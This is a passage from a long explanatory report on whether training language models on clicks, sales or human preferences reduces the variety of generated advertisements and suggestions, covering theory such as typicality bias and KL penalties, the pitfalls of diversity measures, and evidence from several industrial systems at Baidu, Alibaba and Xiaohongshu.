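Here r_true is how good the text really is for its purpose. The second term measures how typical the text is by the probability a base model gives it. If α is above zero, people rate typical text higher than its quality deserves.

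To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human-rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. Using two base models to measure typicality, the researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

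Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose four framings are equally good, and the reference model uses them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Without typicality bias, training would leave those shares unchanged. If α equals β, γ is 2, so training squares each share and rescales the results to 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent. Typicality bias thus raises the chance that two users get the same framing from 30 to 39 percent.

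The estimates of α don't show how strong this effect would be in an advertising tool. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, and helpfulness ratings are on a different scale from AdLlama's scores. More importantly, raters have to read an answer, while people scrolling through Facebook may stop only for something unusual. If clicks favored unusual text, α would be negative and γ would fall below 1, making the shares more even. AdLlama could still have some typicality bias, because it was developed from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on people's preferences.

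### How small leads grow during training

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, but the path matters too. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe reward training for image generators with the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competition within a population:

dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r_avg)

w_k is the share of outputs with form k, r_k is the average reward for those outputs, and r_avg is the average reward over all outputs. Training increases w_k when r_k is above the current r_avg and decreases it when r_k is below.

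In the bookshop example, the average reward starts at 0.3. Questions and discounts both score above that, so both become more common, which raises the average. By the time questions make up 64 percent of advertisements, the average is about 0.45, and discounts, which score 0.4, are becoming less common as well. Without a KL penalty, this continues until almost every advertisement is a question, even though discounts score nearly as high.

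Solving the equation gives each form a share proportional to its starting share times exp(r_k t), where t is the training time. This is the formula for the best penalized model with t in place of 1/β. Training for ten units of time without a penalty therefore produces the same shares as a β of 0.1, and training for fifty produces the same shares as a β of 0.02, so stopping early acts like a stronger penalty. Jiang and colleagues chose a version of AdLlama from before its text deteriorated. They did this for quality, but it may also have preserved some variety.

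Under the replicator equation, two forms with equal rewards keep their relative shares. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation in which they don't. Their model adjusts a separate raw score for each outcome by ordinary gradient steps, and the ratio between outcomes i and j changes as follows:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

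Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose questions and discounts both score 0.5, the average is 0.4, and the model uses questions 30 percent of the time and discounts 20 percent. Questions get 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and discounts get 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Questions pull further ahead only because they were already more common, and this advantage grows as their lead does.

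Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested whether this can happen from a perfectly even start. They trained a toy model without a KL penalty on 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. In each of five runs, the model came to produce mainly one of the three correct outputs. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

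Different outputs win in different runs because of chance. In a small batch of samples, one correct output usually appears more often than the others. Each appearance earns the same reward, so the most frequent output gets the largest total update and becomes more likely in the next batch. An output that falls to 1 percent has an 8 percent chance of appearing in a batch of eight, and it can't recover unless it appears. When the researchers gave one correct output a head start, it won all five runs.

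If five businesses had each trained one of those toy models, most pairs would have ended up with different favorites, whereas sharing one model would have given all five the same favorite, even if it had become the favorite purely by chance. A language model is more complicated than the toy because an update for a bookshop's prompt also changes what it writes for a plumber, which could either spread an accidental favorite or dilute it.

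Sinha and colleagues overstate the case for a tool like AdLlama when they call collapse inevitable. They write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected reward, but a KL penalty changes that objective. They acknowledge elsewhere that the penalty opposes collapse, although it needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when the penalized objective is fully optimized, equally rewarded texts keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the penalty's strength, β.

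That still allows concentrated output when the rewards are equal. If the reference model uses questions fifteen times as often as equally good stories, the best penalized model does too. Training also makes texts more alike by removing worse options. If two of the five framings were equally good and training eliminated the other three, the chance of a match would rise from 20 to 50 percent, even though the two good framings remained equally common. Much of that increase might be worth having, because people would no longer see the bad advertisements.

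### What keeps texts different

As long as the reference model gives every text some probability, the best penalized model does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but it is a weak one for an advertiser. With β at 0.02, the bookshop's tool would write a joke only about once in 490 million advertisements.

The reference model gives more protection when β is large. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case in which one answer scores 0.75 and another scores 1.0, but the reference model produces the lower-scoring answer nearly seven times as often. After training, the higher-scoring answer becomes the more common one only when β is below about 0.13.

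How much variety a model has before reward training depends on its earlier training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares general-purpose models at successive training stages and finds that the stage at which variety falls depends on the model's lineage, so reward training isn't always the cause. The loss was mainly in meaning, while variety of wording stayed stable or even increased. Training a model to imitate examples doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with too little variety, and with enough examples all four came close to the variety of the human answers. But imitation reproduces the variety of its examples, and many of AdLlama's examples came from another language model.

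Differences between users' inputs can do more to keep texts different. The formula applies separately to each prompt, so a model could collapse completely to one framing for each trade, always using a question for bookshops and a discount for plumbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that different prompts collapse to different modes, although they mean different kinds of request, such as asking for one joke or for a list of jokes with their probabilities. This effect is weaker for two bookshops that want the same thing, because their texts would diverge only if the differences between their prompts changed the ranking of framings.

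Users also choose which of the model's texts the public sees. Suppose the five versions that Meta's tool can offer are independent samples, and a bookshop wants one that tells a customer's story. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 67 percent before training and 36 percent after training with β at 0.1. An owner who keeps asking for more versions can recover much of the variety that training has made rare.

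Choosing among several options can also make advertisements more alike. If the bookshop and the gym both look for an opening question, each will nearly always find one among five options, and their chance of matching rises from 47 percent to about 99 percent. Editing affects framing less. An owner who replaces "Looking for your next great read?" with "Have you finished the new Ishiguro?" has written a sentence no gym would use, but the advertisement still opens with a question.

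## How is similarity between texts measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Whether two advertisements count as alike depends on what the measure compares. Take again the advertisements from two bookshops (A and B) and a gym (C):

- A: "Looking for your next great read? Visit us today"
- B: "Need a new novel? Drop in this weekend"
- C: "Looking for your next great workout? Visit us today"

A reader would pair A with B, which make the same pitch, but software that compares words would pair A with C.

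### Shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A and C each contain eight two-word runs and share six of them, such as "visit us", while A and B share none. A common score, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. For two-word runs, A and C together score 10/16, or 0.63, and A and B score 1, the maximum. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's n-grams overlap with those of the others. A compression ratio measures how much a program such as gzip shrinks a file of all the texts, since repeated phrases take up less space.

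These measures take little compute and are good at catching copied phrases, but they are poor at detecting repeated ideas. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to write five replies to a prompt with different content, then to choose one reply and rephrase it five times. A measure of ideas should rate the first set as more diverse. Across three writing tasks, distinct-n scores correlated with the true difference between the sets at 0.33 to 0.57, while human ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.85.

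Tevet and Berant also varied a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. Distinct-n followed these changes more closely than human ratings did, which suggests that temperature mostly affects form. A platform that raised the temperature could report more varied advertisements even though every bookshop still received the same idea. Nonsense can also raise the score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that shuffling the words in sentences creates new n-grams, but people don't consider the shuffled sentences more diverse.

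### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |u| is the length of u. With only two entries per vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. For n texts, the usual measure of homogeneity is the average over all pairs:

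H = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Whether an encoder rates two texts as similar depends on what its developers trained it to detect. *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a software tool for measuring similarity between texts, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays (1 minus the cosine) was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an encoder for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. Mixing topics may have hidden some convergence in meaning, because two essays on different subjects will be far apart whoever writes them.

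Average similarity also becomes less informative as variety grows. Suppose a large set of advertisements is evenly divided among completely unrelated ideas. With two ideas, the average similarity is about 0.5. Doubling the number of ideas from ten to twenty lowers the average only from 0.1 to 0.05.

### Effective numbers and counts of ideas

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that does double in this case. It starts with a table K containing the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of texts, n, and computing the eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to 1. They show how evenly the texts spread over independent directions of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

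Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If the texts are completely unlike one another, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Scores between 1 and n give an effective number of different texts. For example, two texts with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 texts.

The score still depends on the definition of similarity, as the three advertisements show:

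| Definition of similarity | Similar pairs | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in common | A and C, 0.8 | 2.35 |
| Same trade | A and B, 1 | 1.89 |
| Same style, a question and then an invitation | All pairs, 1 | 1 |

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Each successive set had more topics, covered its topics more evenly, or had topics that differed more from each other. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order. The Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against it. No measure responded to only one of the three changes. So if the Vendi score of Meta's advertisements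 fell, Meta couldn't tell from the score alone whether the tool had dropped some framings, was overusing one of them, or had made them all more alike.

Another approach sorts the texts by idea and counts the groups. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) splits model answers into separate claims, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates an effective number of groups, which is the exponential of the entropy of the groups' shares. If 70 percent of advertisements ask a question and three other framings have 10 percent each, the plain count is 4 but the effective number is 2.6.

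Plain counts also depend on how many texts are compared. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that in an experiment on inventing toys, 6 percent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent from people working without it. An idea that is unique among 50 people may not be unique among 5,000, so a fair comparison needs groups of equal size. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) instead uses the rate of repetition to estimate how many ideas a model could produce in total. With one prompt, 13.8 percent of the ideas were repeats, and the estimated total was about 3,700.

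Someone must still decide when two ideas are the same. Repetition will appear far more common if every invitation to a bookshop counts as one idea than if invitations to browse and invitations to meet an author count as two.

### Comparing a model with what it learned from

None of these scores comes with a baseline. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use the human writing that a model probably learned from. They say that a model shows generative monoculture if its output varies less than this source material on some chosen attribute:

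Dispersion(h(model's texts)) < Dispersion(h(human texts))

Here h extracts the attribute, such as how positive a review is, and dispersion can be any measure of spread, such as entropy.

Wu and colleagues compared ten human reviews of each of 742 books with up to ten from each model. They used a program to label each review positive or negative. Human reviews were more than 95 percent positive for only 2.8 percent of books. The figure was 5.9 percent for the base model Llama 2 and 82.1 percent for the preference-trained Llama 2 Chat. Since AdLlama was built from a smaller Llama 2 Chat, some narrowing may have happened before click training.

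Narrower output isn't always worse. When models wrote computer programs, their solutions were more alike than people's but also more than twice as likely to be correct.

The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because many people wrote the human reviews while the model answered the same request repeatedly. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat to write as various named people, the figure fell from 82.1 to 58.1 percent of books. Different advertisers also give a model different inputs, so repeating one request would underestimate how much their advertisements differ.

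A fall in dispersion doesn't show which content has disappeared. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined this in *Narrowing the Horizon* by comparing eight model families before and after post-training. They asked each model for a solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, then extracted keywords from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics. The average distance between keywords fell after post-training. Renewable energy became much more common in the answers, while nuclear energy and alternative economic systems became rarer.

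Peter and colleagues found that the odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large models after post-training. They describe this as 45 times more likely, which can overstate the change in how many answers mention it. If 30 percent of a base model's answers mentioned renewables, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this to 95 percent, about three times as many answers. Answers also tended to become more concise, which may have left less room for a second or third topic.

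The same method could show whether training a model on clicks replaces customers' stories with discounts in its advertisements. But since the baseline is another model's output rather than human writing, we wouldn't learn whether those advertisements vary less than the ones people write themselves.

### When longer texts look more alike

Text length affects measures of both wording and meaning. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for a set of full news articles and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. A higher ratio means more repetition, so the same journalists seem more repetitive when the sample includes more of each article.

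Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that text length can create an apparent trend in embedding similarity. They re-examined Liu's earlier study of 6.06 million comments posted on two political Reddit forums from 2019 to 2025. In that study, conservatives' comments seemed to become more alike after December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, while liberals' comments changed much less. The study measured similarity as the mean pairwise cosine between embeddings from DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to judge sentence similarity.

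To test the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The comments had the same authors and subjects at every length, but their mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is eight times the rise the original study reported for conservatives.

DeBERTa's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even two random comments have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Longer comments lie closer to this common direction and therefore closer to one another, regardless of content. Length can also raise similarity in encoders trained to compare sentences. With one of them, BGE, the average cosine rose from 0.45 to 0.61 as the comments got longer, while with another, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

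On Reddit, conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. The similarity score fell and then leveled off along with comment length. The original analysis assumed the fall would continue, so it counted the plateau as a rise in similarity.

Liu and Shu tested how much of the result could be due to comment length by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from both forums and all years. This kept the lengths but removed any connection to what each group was saying at the time. Averaged over fifty repetitions, the random comments reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. In another test, they cut one fixed pool of comments to the lengths seen each month, which reproduced 78 percent. When they compared comments only with others of similar length, the difference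 was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders.

They also examined 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two of its technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. But answers there had grown longer instead of shorter, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, so length alone could account for the entire rise in similarity.

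This doesn't prove that the ideas stayed equally varied, because the effect of length could hide a real change. AI might also have caused people to write longer answers, which would be a real effect but wouldn't mean that people were saying the same things.

Shared events can also make similarity measures misleading. Reddit comments became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. Black Friday and Christmas may similarly make advertisements more alike, so a platform that compared a new model's advertisements from December with the old model's from July could mistake a seasonal effect for homogenization.

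Liu and Shu also rated 31 studies of homogenization for their exposure to the length problem. The table shows how many they put at medium risk or higher:

| Type of encoder | Studies comparing groups at one time | Studies comparing periods |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained to compare sentences | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Trained to compare sentences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
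| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

A study rated at risk may still be right, and only its own data could show whether it is. The ratings are Liu and Shu's judgments, four of them based on incomplete information. Still, the table suggests that experiments comparing groups at one time are fairly safe if they use a suitable encoder, while studies of change over time need more care.

### A correction that reverses the result

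Centering, a common remedy for vectors that all point the same way, subtracts the average vector from each text's vector. Researchers often then renormalize, rescaling each result to a length of 1. Liu and Shu tested this on 293 stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, who had found that stories written with an AI-generated idea were more alike than stories written without one.

With raw embeddings, the AI-assisted stories still appeared more alike than the unaided ones under all three encoders, including DeBERTa. Centering and renormalizing the embeddings reversed the result under all three, making the AI-assisted stories appear 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike.

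This happened because the AI-assisted stories were closer to the average of all the stories, two thirds of which came from the AI-assisted groups. For example, on a map with that average at its center, two AI-assisted stories might be 1 unit to the left, one of them 2 units up and the other 2 down. Two unaided stories might be 2 units to the right, one 3 units up and the other 3 down. The AI-assisted stories are 4 units apart and the unaided ones 6, so the AI-assisted pair is more alike. Renormalizing moves every story to a distance of 1 from the center. The AI-assisted stories are then 1.79 units apart and the unaided ones 1.66, so the unaided pair seems more alike.

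Centering alone can't do this, because subtracting the same vector from every text leaves the distances between them unchanged. When Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the average of its own group, without renormalizing, they recovered the original effect.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, used centering and renormalizing to study 61,565 programs people submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in wording, but embeddings showed no convergence in approach. Renormalizing could have hidden some convergence, but Burtch also found no narrowing of approach using a measure related to the Vendi score, without renormalizing. Length remains a concern because Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the 12 studies comparing periods, including this one, had adjusted its similarity scores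 for length.

### What a fair comparison of advertisers needs

Liu and Shu recommend that researchers who measure homogeneity with embeddings do the following:

- Report how similar random pairs of texts are, and how much of the score comes from the few directions that dominate the embeddings.
- Use encoders trained to compare sentences.
- Compare texts of similar length, and prefer measures that don't renormalize.
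- Run the length-only placebo and publish it beside the main result.
- Check whether a shared topic, such as a news event, explains the similarity.
- Repeat the analysis with several encoders and starting dates, and test it on artificial data with no real effect.

The last check matters because a statistical test can produce too many false positives. On artificial Reddit data with no change in length, a test that should have produced false positives 5 percent of the time did so 10 to 15 percent of the time.

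Matching lengths would be especially important when comparing AdLlama with the imitation model, because AdLlama's length penalty may make its advertisements longer or shorter than the imitation model's. AdLlama's reward model was trained on texts of 100 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 17 to 170 words, and the truncation test found large changes in similarity over much the same range.

The two models also need the same inputs. Meta could give both models the same requests from 500 bookshops, take one suggestion per shop from each model, and compare each model's suggestions across shops. Using every text from the trial would mix variety within businesses with variety between them, and AdLlama's advertisers ran more versions each. Meta should also compare the advertisements that the shops published after choosing and editing the suggestions.

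The result will depend on the comparison group. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree more than expected can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions used. Meta would therefore have to state whether it was comparing AdLlama with the imitation model or with advertisers working alone.

Wording, topic and idea each need a separate score. Burtch tested the two Kaggle measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. As intended, the wording measure grouped the programs by variable names and the embedding measure grouped them by method. An advertising researcher could write five pitches, each in five wordings, for several trades, then keep only the measures that respond to the difference they are meant to detect.

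It also helps to choose the measures before seeing the results, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) did with its scores for wording, meaning and style. Otherwise a platform could report only the score that looked best. For example, if training on clicks gave every bookshop the same pitch in different words, an n-gram score like the one Baidu uses for RELATE could show no loss of variety.

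## Has training on clicks or sales been seen to reduce variety?

Developers have measured variety in at least five systems that learn from clicks or sales. In three, training reduced variety unless the developers added a reward to protect it. In the other two, the click reward seems to have increased variety slightly. Nearly all of these measurements compare texts that a single user might see, and none compares what independent users published before and after training.

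### Baidu's search advertisements

*RELATE* describes a model that writes search advertisements for Baidu. The model writes a title and a description based on the user's search (for example, "how to correct myopia"), the keyword the advertiser bid on and details such as the content of the advertiser's web page. The researchers trained it from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, using 400,000 real search ads.

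The main reward is predicted conversion. A separate model estimates the chance that someone who sees the ad will click on it and then do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. Other rewards cover length, format, relevance, accuracy and legal risk. To discourage stock phrases, the researchers added a penalty:

diversity reward = −Σ I(g ∈ G_high) Δd

The sum runs over every n-gram g in the ad that is 2 to 10 words long. G_high is the set of n-grams that appear unusually often in the model's ads. I is 1 if g is in G_high and 0 otherwise, and Δd is the size of each penalty. An ad that shares only "visit us" with many others gets one penalty. An ad that repeats a common ten-word sentence gets 45, because the sentence contains 45 n-grams of these lengths.

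The researchers trained five versions of the model, adding one component each time, and compared them after 150 training steps:

| What training rewards | Predicted conversion | Diversity | Relevance, accuracy and legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversion added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Relevance, accuracy and legal risk added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
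| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

The full system uses the same rewards as the version above it, but it penalizes the tokens that form common phrases or risky words instead of the whole ad.

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversion and cut the diversity score by more than half. The ads also became less relevant, less accurate or riskier, so some of the predicted gain probably came from text that Baidu wouldn't want to publish. When the researchers also rewarded relevance, accuracy and low risk, predicted conversion fell by 0.136 percentage points, about as much as when they had added the diversity reward.

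The diversity score is the training reward, so its rise to 0.894 shows little more than that the training worked. The fall to 0.211 is better evidence, because neither of the first two versions was trained with a diversity reward.

Even so, the fall has several possible explanations. A longer ad contains more n-grams and can incur more penalties, but the researchers don't report how long each version's ads were. They also give no error bars and mention no repeated runs. A drop from 0.478 to 0.211 seems too large to be noise, but the rise from 0.923 to 0.965 might not be. The published formula can only give zero or a negative number, yet all the reported scores are positive, so the researchers must have rescaled them without explaining how. The conversion figures in the table are predictions by the model that supplied the reward, so they could overstate how many more people would have bought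 something.

It is also unclear whose ads the score compares. The model writes five ads for each search during training, so a phrase could become common because many advertisers' ads contain it or because it recurs in versions of the same ad. The researchers don't separate these two cases.

Like other n-gram scores, this one can miss ideas repeated in different words. The researchers give three example ads from the full system, for weight loss, short-sightedness and hair loss. All three descriptions divide the problem into stages or degrees of severity and offer advice for each. Only one of the three baseline ads does this. Three chosen examples can't establish a trend, but they show how ads for unrelated businesses could follow the same plan without sharing a phrase. The researchers leave a reward for variety of meaning to future work.

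Baidu deployed the full system, which raised the conversion rate by 9.19 percent over an older production model in a live test. A model trained to imitate selected ads, including ones that had attracted many clicks, had already achieved a gain of 5.25 percent. If both figures use the same baseline, the full system's advantage over the imitation model was about 3.7 percent. The full system, which was trained on conversions, was also more varied than the models it replaced, with a diversity score of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the imitation model and 0.75 for the oldest model.

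The live test didn't include a version without the diversity penalty, so we don't know whether the penalty reduced sales for Baidu's advertisers. It could have increased them. The researchers added the penalty partly because people stop responding to an ad they have seen too often.

### Suggested image edits

*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that suggests image edits in Qwen App, Alibaba's chatbot. After the app produces an image, the model generates roughly six suggestions for the next edit, and the app shows three of them at random. Users can ignore the suggestions, but if they tap one, it determines how their picture is edited.

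The researchers first trained the model to imitate checked examples and then trained it on clicks. They trained their click reward model on about 173,000 pairs, each with a suggestion the user clicked and one higher on the screen that the user passed over. They left out suggestions below the clicked one because the user might never have seen them.

The reward model gave higher scores to longer suggestions. When the researchers padded ten suggestions with words that didn't change the edit, all ten scored higher. Training on the click score alone then raised the average length from 11.9 to 17.0 Chinese characters, which is longer than the same number of characters in English. AdLlama's developers had a similar problem with length.

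The suggestions within each list also became more repetitive when the researchers added click training. Redundancy rose from 17.2 to 28.1 percent, even though they also rewarded correct format, short text and staying close to the earlier model's writing. They then added a reward based on the two most similar suggestions in each list, which lowered redundancy to 19.1 percent. Rebalancing the rewards lowered it further, to 11.9 percent.

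In a separate comparison, the researchers rewarded the model for using different words in each suggestion. Redundancy stayed at around 28 to 30 percent because the model could repeat an idea using synonyms. This is a reason to be cautious about RELATE's high diversity scores, which also depend on wording.

Click training increased the share of suggestions that were impossible or pointless, such as removing a hat that nobody in the picture is wearing. The rate of these visual errors was 3.0 percent after imitation training, 3.7 percent after click training with the diversity reward, and 4.4 percent after click training without it. The researchers then added a program that checks suggestions against the image during training, and the rate fell to 0.9 percent.

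A two-week live test suggests that these errors mattered to users. The figures show the improvement over a model that had instructions but no extra training:

| Version | Clicks on suggestions | Users keeping the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | +25.3% | +13.7% |
| Click training added | +33.5% | +7.5% |
| Image checks added | +32.7% | +16.3% |

The click-trained version got the most clicks, but its users kept fewer of the resulting images than users of the imitation model did. An advertiser could face the same problem if an ad attracted more clicks but fewer sales.

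### One suggestion for nearly every image

Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call a genericization stress test. They removed the diversity reward and the reward for staying close to the earlier model's writing, which left the click score as the only learned signal. The average click score rose by 0.31 after 30 steps, 1.25 after 80 and 2.46 after 160. By then, reuse of suggestions across images had reached 99.9 percent. The researchers describe this as essentially one generic edit reused for nearly every image.

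Redundancy within each list was only 0.1 percent. A user would have seen three different suggestions, with no sign that everyone else was getting the same ones. As with the randomly chosen framings in the earlier example, each user can see varied output even when there is almost no variety between users.

Of the five systems, this one comes closest to showing homogenization between users. The test images came from 500 separate sessions, so they roughly stand in for different people. But the researchers measured the edits the model suggested, not the ones people chose, and they designed the test to provoke a failure.

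With all the rewards, including clicks, reuse across images was 54.3 percent, slightly below the imitation model's 57.3 percent, so the full training left the model a little less generic. The researchers don't report reuse for the click-trained version without image checks, so we can't tell whether clicks raised it and the checks then lowered it.

Even 54.3 percent may be far more repetition than people would produce on their own. In a sample of 100,000 follow-up requests from the app, the researchers classed only 3.8 percent as generic edits that would work on any image. But they measured reuse differently, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Much of the gap could also come from imitation training, since the model already had a high rate of reuse before it was trained on clicks.

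### More clicks, less variety

In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Baidu's AI assistant to suggest what a user might ask next. The two tasks were to write three follow-up questions and to write roughly eight short phrases, such as "more elegant", that users could add to a creative-writing request.

The researchers tried several ways of training the model to produce lists with a high predicted click-through rate. KTO, SimPO and DPO are methods that learn from examples of good and bad outputs. Diversity is on a scale from 0 to 100:

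| Training method | Clicks, questions | Diversity, questions | Clicks, writing | Diversity, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 85.6 | – | 81.4 |
| Imitation of high-scoring lists | +19.4% | 80.1 | +4.5% | 75.1 |
| KTO | +30.8% | 77.7 | +7.6% | 72.1 |
| SimPO | +33.0% | 79.3 | +17.0% | 70.6 |
| DPO | +60.2% | 65.7 | +25.5% | 59.4 |
| Full system, with a diversity objective | +70.4% | 86.0 | +30.7% | 82.1 |

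Without a diversity objective, methods that gained more clicks generally lost more variety, roughly as the theory of reward training predicts. The only exception is SimPO on the first task, which did slightly better than KTO on both clicks and variety.

Raw clicks are noisy, and training on them instead of predicted clicks changed the click-through rate by only −1.7 to +4.6 percent across the two tasks. Diversity never fell by more than 4.6 points, compared with about 20 points for DPO on predicted clicks. So a platform might see little loss of variety because its training hasn't worked very well.

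GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored the diversity of the suggestions. It gave full marks only to a suggestion that differed from the user's question, the assistant's answer and the other suggestions. Some of the fall in diversity scores could therefore be due to suggestions repeating the question or answer rather than one another.

The full system regained the lost variety and got more clicks than any of the others. Part of its advantage came from repeated rounds of training, but Min and colleagues also found that removing only the diversity objective slightly lowered the click-through rate. This is plausible for a list of questions, because a user who doesn't want the first question probably won't want a rewording of it but might want a different one.

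A platform that trains only on clicks has a reason to vary the items within each list, but it may have no reason to make one shop's list different from another's.

### Two cases where the click reward did not reduce variety

*Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes 30 headlines for each ad on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content-sharing platform with hundreds of millions of users, so that the platform can show each person the headline closest to their profile. Training uses the average of five rewards, for predicted clicks, diversity, quality, the number of headlines and correct format.

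When the researchers removed the click reward, the headlines became less varied on all five of their measures. Average embedding similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.32. Coverage of 16 possible styles, such as a direct question with an emoji, fell from 63 to 47 percent. Distinct-n barely changed, from 52.9 to 52.8 percent. The click reward seems to have increased variety here, or at least not to have reduced it.

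The researchers also removed the diversity reward and kept the other four. Whether training reduced variety then depended on the measure. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the headlines were less alike in meaning, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to 0.33, but the share of styles they covered also fell, from 57 percent to 49 percent.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, report a similar result for follow-up questions in an Alibaba assistant. They measured how many of a user's likely intentions a list of three questions covered. Coverage was 0.91 for the full system and 0.89 without the click reward. Removing the diversity reward instead lowered coverage to 0.71, still well above the 0.54 measured before reinforcement learning.

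In that last comparison, the researchers kept a rule that penalized questions for sharing too many words and a reward for meeting a list of quality standards, so the results don't isolate the effect of click training. They did not repeat the training runs, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.89 could easily be due to chance.

The results may disagree partly because clicks made up different shares of the reward. At Xiaohongshu, clicks were one of five equally weighted rewards. In the Alibaba assistant, they made up 40 percent of each question's quality score, and diversity was counted separately. In the stress test, they were the only learned signal, and the output collapsed. A modest click reward might remove dull suggestions without outweighing the other rewards. But the systems also differ in their tasks, models and measures of variety, so five cases aren't enough to confirm this.

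Some of these papers can also be expected to report dramatic results, because all five systems come from companies whose researchers were proposing a way to keep output varied, and their method looks better if variety collapses without it. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the worst results describe versions built for comparison, while the systems the companies recommend all include some protection. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes another system for suggesting questions, which also rewards using different words in the three suggestions. Models trained on clicks with no such protection may be fairly rare in practice, although AdLlama's published objective contains no diversity reward.

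### No before-and-after comparison of independent users

No published study appears to compare content from independent users before and after their shared model was trained on clicks or sales. RELATE's phrase counts may combine differences between advertisers with differences between versions of one ad. The stress test compares suggestions for different people's images, but before anyone has chosen a suggestion. The other three systems' scores measure variety within a single list or a single ad's headlines.

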